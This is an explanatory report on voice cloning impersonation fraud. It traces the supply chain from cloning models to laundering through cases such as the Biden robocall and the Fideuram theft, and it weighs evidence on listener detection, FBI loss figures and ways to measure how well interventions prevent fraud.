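# Intervention Points in the Voice Cloning and Impersonation Fraud Supply Chain

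## How voice cloning works and how fraudsters use it

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate speech that sounds like them. Impersonation fraud means obtaining money or access by posing as a person or institution the victim trusts. Fraudsters have combined the two since at least 2019, when they used a clone of an executive's voice to order a manager who worked for him at a British energy company to wire more than $240,000 to a foreign account. Senator Margaret Hassan, ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cited that case in April 2026 letters asking voice cloning companies what they do to keep fraudsters out.

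A fraudster who uses a cloned voice relies on a chain of suppliers, most of which are legitimate businesses. A developer builds the model. A cloning service, which sells voice cloning online and keeps the model on its own servers, may run it for the fraudster, while other firms handle the service's payments and hosting. A telephone network or an online platform carries the voice to the victim, and a bank moves the money. Any of these links can be an intervention point, a place where someone can block, slow, trace or reverse the fraud.

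### From a recording to a voice

Cloning a voice can require as little as ten seconds of recorded speech, according to AIP Publishing, publisher of the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, whereas a synthetic voice like Siri's takes an actor hours to record. A modern cloning model needs so little because it has already learned from thousands of hours of other people's speech how voices sound and vary, and it uses the short recording only to identify which voice to produce.

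Alania-2, a Turkish text-to-speech system from the company PatientDesk AI, is a convenient example because its makers have described it in detail. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, built it for telephone assistants and long narration. Cloning with it goes roughly like this:

1. The user supplies a reference recording of the person.
2. An encoder compresses the recording into lists of 64 numbers, 25 lists for each second of sound. These lists are the numerical representation of the speaker, and they keep the character of the voice in far less data than the original audio.
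3. The user types what the voice should say. Software first spells out figures and abbreviations as a Turkish speaker would pronounce them.
4. The model reads the text alongside the representation of the voice and generates new speech in the same numerical form, 0.16 seconds at a time, taking account of what it has already produced.
5. A decoder turns the numbers back into sound.

These computations are the same whether or not the speaker agreed. The model is not especially large, at 488 million parameters, and training it took around 210 hours of computing time on high-end graphics processors, not counting the work of generating the training data.

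The steps above describe an instant clone, which Alania-2 makes from 3 to 30 seconds of audio without changing the model. For a fine-tuned clone, it uses one to five minutes of audio and trains a small add-on to the model for that one voice. The whole process takes less than five minutes. Fine-tuned clones resembled the speakers more closely in a test with four people, averaging 0.77 on an automatic similarity score with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.66 for instant clones of the same people.

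Both kinds of clone speak from text. Voice conversion instead changes a live or recorded speaker's voice into another person's while keeping the words and timing, so a fraudster can talk, answer questions and interrupt. Hassan's letters to the companies cite researchers at the security firm NCC Group, who concluded in September 2025 that people with limited money and technical skill could already obtain what live conversion requires. Clones that read text are better suited to voicemails and prepared clips, but they are becoming more practical for live calls. Alania-2 starts to speak in a cloned voice about a tenth of a second after it receives the text, so software that writes replies on the spot could use it to carry on a phone conversation.

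### The main frauds

In the family version, the victim hears a relative in distress and a demand for money. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, received one morning in May 2026. A man told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter sobbing and apologising. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, while her daughter was at work. The familiar voice played for only a moment. For the rest of the five hours, a human caller barked instructions and told her not to speak.

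Fraudsters who target companies impersonate an executive who orders a transfer, or somebody who can vouch for the order. In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. The fraudsters used voice cloning only for the follow-up phone call, in which a senior partner at a prominent law firm seemed to give the confirmation that a careful person might have sought anyway. The chairman had his finance department send a total of €95 million, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) attributes this account to two unnamed people familiar with the matter; both banks declined to comment.

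Officials and police officers are useful to impersonate because people expect them to make demands. According to Reuters, fraudsters used the cloned voice of an Italian minister in 2025 to persuade the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which he later got back. In smaller scams, callers tell residents that they have missed jury duty or that there is a warrant for their arrest. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) describes a voicemail in Florida that used the cloned voice of Steve Moser, of the Osceola County sheriff's office, along with his picture. People in Georgia and Pennsylvania received similar calls in the same weeks, but reports from those states mention only that some callers sounded like local officers, which a good mimic or a victim's imagination could explain.

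In celebrity fraud, an online advert shows a famous person apparently recommending an investment or other offer, in a cloned voice and often with matching video. Victims who believe the advert get in touch themselves, so the fraudsters don't need to call them first. Cole points to her own outlet's 2024 reporting on such adverts on YouTube. One clip can reach a very large audience, and hours of clean recordings of celebrities' speech are publicly available to copy.

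Many frauds that use synthetic voices involve no cloning. Romance fraudsters, and callers who claim to work for a bank or a utility, can choose an invented voice from a service's catalogue because the victim has no real voice to compare it with. Safeguards against cloning do not stop these calls. Cloned voices can also deceive machines, including the voice checks that some banks use to authenticate customers.

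### How well people recognise clones

A listener on the phone can ask whether a voice belongs to a particular person, such as their daughter, and whether it belongs to a real person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) put these questions to separate groups in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with the instant cloning tool of ElevenLabs, a large cloning service, using only two recorded responses per speaker.

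In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words in each and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be synthetic. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs when both clips were real and came from one speaker, and for 83% when one clip was a clone. The median was only 11% for pairs of real speakers who sounded alike, so the listeners were not just answering "same" to everything. In a second test, another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or cloned. Half were cloned, and the listeners correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

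*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) comes closest to replicating the identity result. It collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures, using clones from a different commercial system, Cartesia's Sonic 3. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same speaker 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two real recordings of one person. Both rates are lower than in the earlier study, whose speakers recorded all their clips for a single project. The *VIPBench* recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts, and people's voices vary from one occasion to the next. In both studies, listeners accepted a clone as the same speaker about five times for every six times they accepted a real recording. This comparison is loose because Barrington and colleagues report medians across listeners, while *VIPBench* reports shares of all judgments.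 Clones also vary a good deal in how convincing they are. For about a quarter of the clone pairs in *VIPBench*, most listeners heard two different people.

Results on realness scatter more widely. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested 40 real British, American, Australian and Indian voices against their clones and found listeners close to helpless. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a much larger experiment with 138 different sources of synthetic speech, found them moderately competent. The figures are easier to compare as the share of voices that listeners judged to be human:

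| Study | Listeners | Synthetic voices judged human | Real voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with invented AI voices added | 50 | 70% | 72% |
| *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* | 1,768 | 29% | 64% |

Differences in method probably explain much of the spread. Lavan and colleagues gave the cloning tool around four minutes of speech per person, used short sentences read aloud, and removed breaths and background noise from both real and cloned clips, which took away cues listeners might have used. Barrington and colleagues left those sounds in, and their listeners did better on longer and unscripted clips. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking, though their follow-up test, with 30 listeners, was too small to show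 whether length or spontaneity makes the difference. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* covers a broad mix of systems, while the other two experiments used one leading commercial product.

Only one of the experiments placed the voices in a scam. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played people the openings of fake calls about bank, tax and lottery matters, half read by humans and half by a machine, and had them judge which were which. Accuracy was 37.5%, worse than guessing. This is weak evidence at most, because the study had only 22 participants and 16 clips and used invented voices instead of clones. It also fits poorly with the results of Lavan and colleagues, whose listeners found invented voices much easier to spot than clones.

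People have begun to doubt real speech. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* reports that between 2021 and 2026, accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, while accuracy on fake speech hardly changed (72.9% to 71.2%). A bank or hospital that phones someone with an urgent and truthful message has to overcome that doubt. Brief training does not seem to help much. In the experiment behind *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brains responded differently to fake voices after practice, but the listeners got no better at telling them from real ones.

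Evidence is mixed on whether older people are more vulnerable to voice cloning fraud. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists a 2022 experiment in which older participants fell for fakes more often and native speakers of the language had an advantage. However, Barrington and colleagues found no effect of the listener's age, and Arshad cites a Gallup survey in which Americans of all ages fell victim to scams at similar rates.

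The larger gap in this research concerns familiar voices. Del Mastro knew her daughter's voice well, but the listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues were judging strangers, and in 78% of the *VIPBench* judgments the listener could not name the speaker. Tang and Groh cite earlier work in which familiar listeners matched real recordings of a person more accurately, so knowing a voice might help a parent catch a poor clone. But it could also make the fraud easier, because participants in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) often recognised a familiar person in a clone, and recognition is all that the caller needs. Barrington and colleagues also asked listeners to judge who was speaking or whether the speaker was real, which drew their full attention to the voice. The researchers expect people to do worse in real life, where attention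 may be elsewhere, and a parent who believes that a child is in danger is unlikely to be listening for artefacts.

### Legitimate uses

People who lose the ability to speak can use cloning to keep a version of their own voice in a speech device. Lavan and colleagues also mention screen readers for blind users, audiobooks, and voice-overs for adverts and online video, some of which use clones and some invented voices. Producers use cloning to dub actors into other languages in the actors' own voices, although this remains hard for small models. Alania-2 scored only 0.41 for similarity when it spoke Turkish in a voice cloned from an English recording. Clones may even be easier to understand than the people they copy. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* describes an experiment in which listeners correctly identified 67.5% of a clone's words against background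 noise, compared with 54.1% of a human speaker's.

These customers use the same models as the fraudsters, and often the same companies, so every restriction on cloning affects them too. For example, if a service requires the speaker to read a new sentence aloud before it clones the voice, it stops someone who has only a video clip of a stranger, but also a patient who can no longer speak and has only old recordings.

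## Tracing the chain from voice model to stolen money

A voice-cloning fraud has about eight links, from the recording the fraudster copies to the laundering of the proceeds. Usually only the fraudster knows about all of them. A cloning service can read the script a customer types but doesn't know who will hear it. A bank can see someone's savings move to an unfamiliar account but doesn't hear the call that prompted the transfer.

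The second link is the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish them for download as open weights, so anyone can run the model without going through the developer.

| Link | Who operates it | What they can see | How easily an offender can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source recording | The speaker, or whoever posted or stored the recording | At most, who viewed or downloaded it | Very easily for a public figure, less so for someone with little speech online |
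| Model weights | The developer and the website that hosts the download | Downloads of open weights, but not what people do with them | Easily while similar models are available; nobody can recall copies that people already have |
| Cloning service or local software | A company, or the offender on their own computer | A service sees the recording, the script, the finished audio and the customer's account. With local software, no outsider sees anything | Easily, by switching to another service or to open weights |
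| Payment and hosting for the tool | Card companies, payment processors, cloud and web hosting firms | Who pays whom and which sites they serve, but rarely the audio | Easily for a customer with a second card, less so for a cloning service that loses its payment processor |
| Contact data | Data brokers, public registers, social networks, sellers of stolen data | Who bought or looked up the data, but rarely why | Easily, since several sources often hold the same details |
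| Delivery | Phone companies, messaging apps, advertising platforms | Phone companies see numbers, times and volumes, but not normally the words. Advertising platforms see the advert and who paid for it | Fairly easily, though new numbers and accounts cost time and money |
| Victim's transfer | The victim's bank or a money transfer company | The amount, the recipient and how the customer usually behaves | With difficulty, because the victim chose the bank; the offender can only suggest another way to pay |
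| Laundering | Receiving banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, professional launderers | Money arriving and leaving | Easily for a single account, less so for a network that can absorb millions |

The last column gives estimates, based on how these businesses work and on the cases below. Replacement generally gets harder towards the end of the chain. A fraudster can choose among many voice tools, but the victim's savings are in one or two banks.

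The early suppliers can act before the victim hears anything, and a cloning service sees the voice and the script together. In her letter to ElevenLabs for the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asked whether the company flags common scam phrases or voices posing as bank or government officials. She also asked how it keeps banned users from returning and when it reports them to the police.

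Some frauds skip links in the chain. A fake celebrity advert, for example, needs no contact data, and a fraudster who runs an open-weight model at home has no cloning account for a provider to close.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them to save their votes for November. The aim was election interference, so no victim transferred money and nobody had to launder any, but this is still the best case to study because the rest of the chain is public. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, describes it in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), drawing on emails, text messages, company records and an interview with Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible.

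Kramer wrote the script himself and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. On Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance who knew about AI, a street magician from New Orleans. The magician made the recording with ElevenLabs' software and sent back two versions a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid him $150 through Venmo. The FCC's *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024) remarks that all it took was an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150.

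By then Kramer had asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, for a robocall on Sunday night. He sent it a list of likely voters in the Democratic primary. The caller ID he chose was the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. He had found the number in the campaign's public filings. The calls were due to start at 6:15 pm, and by 7:12 pm Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 of them using the equipment of a sister company, Life Corp. Lingo Telecom put some of the calls onto the telephone network.

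Several of these suppliers had strong clues. ElevenLabs' software processed a script in which Biden's voice discouraged Democrats from voting. Voice Broadcasting had the whole message and, with Kramer's permission, added a line telling voters to call the borrowed number to stop further calls. Lingo labelled the calls as legitimate although the number was false, according to the law firm Cooley's *FCC proposes big fines for robocall violations* (2024). Kramer later said that neither the magician nor the calling company knew what he was planning.

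The former party chair noticed Kramer's calls when puzzled voters began phoning at about 6:17 pm, and reported his calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning, long after the last one had gone out. The operation took about an hour, so complaints could help investigators find Kramer but could hardly have stopped him.

Kramer assured the magician that nobody could trace the calls, because he had faked the number. But the fake number changed only what appeared on voters' phones, so each company that handled a call could still identify the customer that had passed it on. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that traces illegal calls for the American phone industry, identified Lingo as the first provider in the path. Lingo named Life, and on 7 February Life named Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer. That was 17 days after the calls and more than two weeks before the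 magician told the story to NBC News.

Phone records could not show which tool had made the voice, but Pindrop, a voice security company, analysed the audio and attributed it to ElevenLabs. The magician's account agreed. Both kinds of evidence are unusual. Kramer's robocall was a fixed recording that went to answering machines as well as people, so there was plenty of audio to analyse. Someone who takes a live call from a fraudster often has no recording, and a fraudster's helpers have good reason to keep quiet.

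The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for using a false caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm. His imitation of the president helped to show that intent. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Lingo initially faced a $2 million penalty but settled for $1 million and agreed to stricter caller ID authentication and more thorough know-your-customer checks. New Hampshire and a task force of state attorneys general sent Life cease-and-desist demands. The FCC's history of the proceedings lists no penalty for ElevenLabs, Voice Broadcasting or the magician.

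New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. Although the trace was nearly complete and he admitted organising the calls, a Belknap County jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025 (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025; Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025).

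### Two financial cases with missing links

Prosecutors in Milan are investigating the Fideuram fraud of February 2026, in which the bank's chairman had €95 million sent abroad. Many outlets have covered it, but most of the detail comes from one newspaper, Corriere della Sera, so the story is less well confirmed than the number of reports might suggest, though Reuters had two sources of its own.

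Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) describes the pretext. The supposed chief executive of Intesa said technical problems prevented Intesa from making the payments itself. The chairman knew the impersonated lawyer personally, and emails that appeared to come from the lawyer's firm supplied the account details. The sum was large but not bizarre for a bank that manages €450 billion.

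American prosecutors describe a very similar method in charges made public in November 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) names three men arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom, whom the United States is trying to extradite. "Super intelligence" is the prosecutors' term for what news outlets call AI. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the indictment alleges that between July 2024 and February 2026 the group posed as chief executives who needed help with a confidential deal, then referred employees to lawyers it also impersonated. Companies lost more than $129 million. The named losses range from $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. No court has yet tested these allegations.

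More detail on the laundering appears in Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a small news site's summary of the prosecutors' announcement. For Fideuram, the recovery figures come from il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026). Put together, the public record looks like this:

| Link | Fideuram | American indictment |
|---|---|---|
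| Source recording | Not public; the lawyer's talks or interviews are possible sources | Not public |
| Model and cloning tool | Not public | Not public |
| Payment and hosting for the tool | Not public | Not public |
| Contact data | Not public, including how the offenders knew that the chairman and the lawyer were acquainted | Not public |
| Delivery | WhatsApp, a phone call and emails; the accounts and phone route are not public | Calls with an imitated voice or image; the route is not public |
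| Victim's transfer | €95 million, mainly to China and Hong Kong | More than $129 million, to accounts in nine countries |
| Laundering | €59 million recovered; the other €36 million is probably in bitcoin | Conversion to cryptocurrency, allegedly with two of the accused as launderers |

The end of the chain is the best documented, since banks keep detailed records and investigators can follow the money. An alert from Fideuram led to more than €40 million being blocked in China, and an Italian court order in May froze another €13 million in Portugal. The offenders are harder to identify. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) reports that the name in the prosecutors' register of suspects may belong to a false identity.

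The most important missing detail is which tool the offenders used. If they used a commercial service, its staff might have been able to refuse to clone the voice or to identify the customer. If they ran an open-weight model on their own computer, no company could have done either. We also don't know whether they typed the words or used voice conversion, although a phone call to a wary banker probably required quick answers. Without this information, nobody can say which safeguard would have prevented the theft.

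It is also unclear how much of the $129 million depended on cloning. Prosecutors say that one of the accused mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", with lines to persuade employees not to talk to colleagues. Employees can't recognise the voice of a lawyer they have never spoken to, so a confident actor might have been enough for that part. Cloning would matter more for impersonating the chief executive, whose voice employees may have heard many times.

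The Milan prosecutors are investigating two more bank frauds that reportedly used cloned voices. In one, a bank manager authorised about €24 million in May, and investigators recovered part of it in Barcelona after it had passed through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. The other cost a smaller bank about €2 million. Prosecutors have not connected the three cases, which could be the work of one group or of several that have learned the same method.

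### Lone offenders and organised groups

Kramer was close to a lone offender. He had the idea, wrote the script and hired outsiders for the rest, all within about three days. People who work like this depend on ordinary suppliers and leave emails, payments and customer records with them. One supplier's refusal might have stopped Kramer, because he had only until Tuesday's vote to find a replacement.

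Organised groups divide the work among specialists, some of whom serve many frauds at once. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged in Money Laundering Conspiracy* (2026) concerns three men accused of laundering money from many email frauds against American companies. The Department of Justice's *Three Accused of Defrauding the Elderly via Gold Bar Scam* (2026) describes a scheme that took $8 million from elderly people. The callers were outside the United States, while police arrested the three defendants in Maine, Texas and Illinois. A group that clones voices also needs callers and launderers, though neither case is about voice cloning.

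Even a fraud that takes a small amount can involve more than one offender. Hassan's letter mentions a New York man who went to prison for his part in a fraud that took around $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The letter's only evidence of cloning is that the victims said they had heard their relatives' voices, which doesn't indicate what tool might have been used.

The largest operations are scam centres, many of them in Southeast Asia, where large numbers of workers, some held against their will, commit fraud full time. These centres can employ technicians, buy phone access and contact data in bulk, and get other supplies from criminal marketplaces. There is little public evidence about which voice tools they use. They often commit romance and investment fraud under invented identities, which does not require a cloned voice.

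The same measure can therefore affect the two kinds of offender differently. A lone fraudster who loses an account with a cloning service may lack the skill to set up an alternative, whereas a scam centre can install local software once and share it with everyone in the building. However, the centre has to move stolen money every day and needs a steady supply of accounts to receive it, so banks have many more chances to notice a centre than to notice someone who commits a single fraud.

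## Measuring the fraud and testing whether an intervention works

Nobody knows how much money people lose to cloned voices. The nearest official figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints mentioned AI, or about 2.2%. Reported losses in those complaints were $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.877 billion total. The FBI did not track AI separately in earlier years, so these figures can serve as a baseline but can't show a trend.

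### What the FBI's figures include

Investment fraud accounts for most of the money:

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | Share of all AI-related losses | Share of all losses to this type of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | 71% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $19 million | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19 million | 2.1% | 2.0% |
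| Government impersonation | $7 million | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Business email compromise includes frauds that use phone or video calls to trick a business into transferring money, so a fake call from a chief executive would usually count as this type of fraud. The FBI reports losses of just over $5 million from calls by a supposed relative in distress. That is 0.6% of AI-related losses if all of those calls involved AI, but the FBI does not make clear whether they did, so losses from calls that cloned a relative's voice could be smaller.

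None of these figures isolates voice cloning. The FBI's AI label means that a complaint refers to AI in some way, which could be to a chatbot's messages, a fake photograph or a sales pitch for a fraudulent "AI trading" programme. The label therefore probably covers a good deal of investment fraud in which nobody copied a voice. The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. It accounts for about $799 million in losses and 13,496 complaints, and the FBI does not explain where the rest belong.

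The label also misses cases, since a victim who mistook a clone for the real person has no reason to mention AI. The $129 million that one group allegedly took by impersonating chief executives is over four times the AI-related losses to business email compromise in all of 2025. The comparison is rough because the group was active for more than a year and a half, some of its victims were outside the United States, and some of the thefts may not have needed cloning. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved, and cites the gap between AI-related investment losses and the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud overall. That may be right, but the gap would look the same if most of those frauds involved no AI.

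Other complainants probably blame AI by mistake, and nobody can check without a recording. Even the attentive listeners Barrington and colleagues tested mistook about a third of real voices for clones. A parent who hears a stranger sobbing on the phone and then learns that their child is safe may conclude that the voice was cloned. As cloning becomes better known, more victims are likely to mention it, even if the number of cloned calls stays the same.

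Many victims never report the fraud. Winters (2026), in *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing*, cites estimates of under-reporting from the FBI and others to put the true cost of online scams at 7 to 25 times the reported $21 billion, or $147 billion to $525 billion. The same multiplier does not necessarily apply to voice cloning, because a company that loses millions may be more likely to report it than a grandparent who loses a few thousand dollars and feels foolish.

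### The $40 billion forecast

The consulting firm Deloitte gave a much larger figure in a 2024 article on banking fraud, which predicted that generative AI could enable American fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure must include nearly everything that victims reported, because the FBI's total for all internet crime that year was $12.5 billion. The forecast is therefore not limited to fraud committed with AI.

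Deloitte scored 26 types of fraud in the FBI's data on their exposure to generative AI. It then assigned growth rates to the types under conservative, base and aggressive assumptions about how widely criminals would adopt the technology. The Korean edition, *생성형AI로 증폭되는 은행업계 딥페이크와 금융사기 위험*, describes $40 billion as the most that losses might reach, and its chart has an additional series that excludes AI-based fraud.

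Reported losses have so far grown about as fast as Deloitte's headline forecast. The forecast rate of 32% a year implies $16.2 billion for 2024 and $21.4 billion for 2025, and the FBI recorded $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion. But only $893 million of the 2025 losses were labeled as AI-related. Fraud was growing quickly before generative AI became widely available, so the match does little to confirm Deloitte's explanation for the growth.

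A later Deloitte forecast is closer to the subject because it covers authorised payment fraud, in which offenders deceive victims into making the transfer themselves. Deloitte expects American losses to rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or $18.2 billion if AI-driven fraud outpaces the defences against it. The $3.3 billion difference is an assumption about what AI might add, not a measured loss.

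### The share of fraud that an intervention averts

With the total so uncertain, it is easier to ask what share of the fraud an intervention prevents. That depends on three quantities:

**averted share = s × b × (1 − d)**

- *s* is the share of fraud that passes through the intervention point.
- *b* is the share of that fraud that the intervention blocks.
- *d* is the share of the blocked fraud that offenders carry out anyway by switching to another tool, channel or target. This switch is called displacement.

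In a hypothetical case, half of all voice cloning fraud uses commercial cloning services, and a new check blocks 80% of that half. Offenders then complete 90% of the blocked frauds with open-weight models instead. The check prevents 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 4%, of all voice cloning fraud.

In another invented case, 90% of the fraud involves a bank transfer. Banks stop only 30% of these transfers, but offenders get the money another way in just 20% of the stopped cases. The bank check therefore prevents 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 22%, of the fraud. This is over five times as much as the earlier measure prevents, even though the bank check has a much lower blocking rate.

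Changing one number at a time shows what holds the cloning check back:

| Invented case | *s* | *b* | *d* | Averted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning check | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4% |
| Cloning check that blocks everything | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Cloning check with less displacement | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Bank check | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | about 22% |

Even a perfect check would gain the service only one percentage point. The service would gain far more if offenders had fewer alternatives, but that depends mostly on other companies and on the developers of open-weight models.

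The values also depend on whether one counts losses or victims. Investment fraud makes up 71% of AI-related losses in the FBI's data but only 19% of AI-related complaints, so *s* for a measure against fraudulent investment adverts is much larger by losses than by victims. Payment routes can also be hard to classify. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for 74% of AI-related losses, but some of those victims presumably bought the cryptocurrency with a bank transfer, which gave their bank a chance to intervene.

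Displacement is the hardest quantity to measure, because successful offenders don't report that they have changed methods. It includes cases where offenders stop using cloning altogether. If a fraudster who can't clone a daughter's voice hires a woman to sob down the phone, and the parent still pays, the intervention hasn't prevented the fraud, but a researcher who counts only cloned calls would record a success. Displacement can also increase as offenders find alternatives and teach them to one another, so an intervention may look more effective in its first month than after a year.

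If two measures work independently, the share of fraud that neither averts is the product of the shares that each fails to avert. For the original cloning check and the bank check, that is 0.96 × 0.784, or about 75%, so together they avert about 25%. Independence here means that the bank check works as well on frauds that get past the cloning check as it would on the rest. If the cloning check averted only frauds that the bank check would also have averted, the total would still be about 22%. Overlap matters more when both measures are strong, since two measures that each avert half the fraud could together avert anything from 50% to 100% of it.

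### What interventions cost legitimate users

An intervention that prevents a lot of fraud may still be a bad idea if it also stops many people from using voice cloning legitimately. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) offers a way to compare the two effects. It begins with the Misuse Chain, in which someone acquires the capabilities needed for a misuse and carries it out, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond.

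Restrictions on models and consent and customer checks at cloning services limit offenders' capabilities. So do measures that deny offenders resources other than AI, such as phone numbers or believable social media accounts. Call blocking and payment delays limit the harm once an attempt is under way. Prosecution, compensation and new rules are responses to the fraud. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* similarly distinguishes model safeguards and access limits from efforts to strengthen society's defences against severe misuse.

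Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer interventions late in the chain, because more is known about the situation by then. Their example is phishing emails, which a language model provider would struggle to distinguish from ordinary marketing. A cloning service that receives the line "Mum, I've had an accident" has the same difficulty, since the customer could be making a radio play.

Almost any restriction impedes some legitimate use as well, and they call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Their equation multiplies two ratios:

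**value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)**

**targetedness ratio = (share of misuses flagged ÷ share of uses flagged) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)**

The product of the value ratio and the targetedness ratio is the harm an intervention prevents divided by the legitimate value it loses. If the product is above 1, the intervention does more good than harm, leaving aside the expense of running it. Suppose that customers of a cloning service make a million legitimate clips worth $10 each and 1,000 fraudulent clips that cause $5,000 of harm each. The value ratio is 0.5, because the service does half as much harm as good. A new check stops 60% of the fraudulent clips and mistakenly blocks 3% of the legitimate ones, so its targetedness ratio is 20. The product is 10, because the check prevents $3 million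 of harm and loses $300,000 of legitimate value.

That calculation assumes that offenders give up when the check stops them. If they complete 90% of the blocked frauds by other means, the check prevents only $300,000 of harm and barely breaks even. The equation has no separate term for this displacement, so it should be counted in the average effect on misuses. Leaving it out makes restrictions early in the chain look more effective than they are. The average value of a use can also hide large differences between uses. A patient who loses her only way to speak in her own voice is harmed much more than someone who cannot make a joke clip.

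Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capabilities are easiest to justify when later interventions do not work well enough, when the potential harm is very large, or when the restriction hardly affects legitimate users. Watermarks and records of who generated what can meet the last condition. They may avert no fraud by themselves, but they can help a platform recognise a fake advert or help the police find a suspect. Their value then appears in the *b* of another intervention, or in the number of offenders deterred by the risk of arrest. The averted-share formula does not include this deterrence.

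Preventing misuse can also benefit legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of spam filters, without which email would be much less useful. Fewer calls using cloned voices might similarly make people more willing to trust a real call from their bank.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Companies and governments offer very different things as proof that an intervention works. From weakest to strongest, they are:

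1. **A stated policy.** A company's terms may forbid impersonation, but they don't establish that anyone enforces the ban.

2. **An audit of whether a safeguard exists.** Testers can try to clone a voice without permission and record whether the service stops them, as auditors of consent checks have done. This gives some idea of *b*, at least for the methods that the testers tried. It does not establish how many fraudsters use the service or where they go after a refusal.

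3. **Counts of blocked attempts.** These show that a safeguard is operating on real traffic. But a company that blocked a million attempts may have missed ten thousand or ten million, and one persistent offender can account for hundreds of blocks. A rising count could mean better protection or simply more attacks.

4. **Losses before and after.** A fall in total losses is closer to what matters, and it allows for displacement if the figures cover all the places offenders might go. However, losses also change with the economy, police operations, the habits of criminals and victims' willingness to report.

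5. **Comparison with an unaffected group.** If losses fall among customers who have a new protection and not among similar customers who don't, a general trend cannot explain the difference. Assigning the protection at random makes it more likely that the groups really are similar.

Estimates of money saved are usually best grouped with counts of blocked attempts. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, reports that the FBI's Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 and saved them an estimated $226 million. About 78% had not realised they were being scammed, so many would probably have kept paying. But the dollar figure depends on an assumption about how much more each victim would have sent. Money the FBI has frozen in a bank account is firmer evidence, although the fraudster may still steal from someone else.

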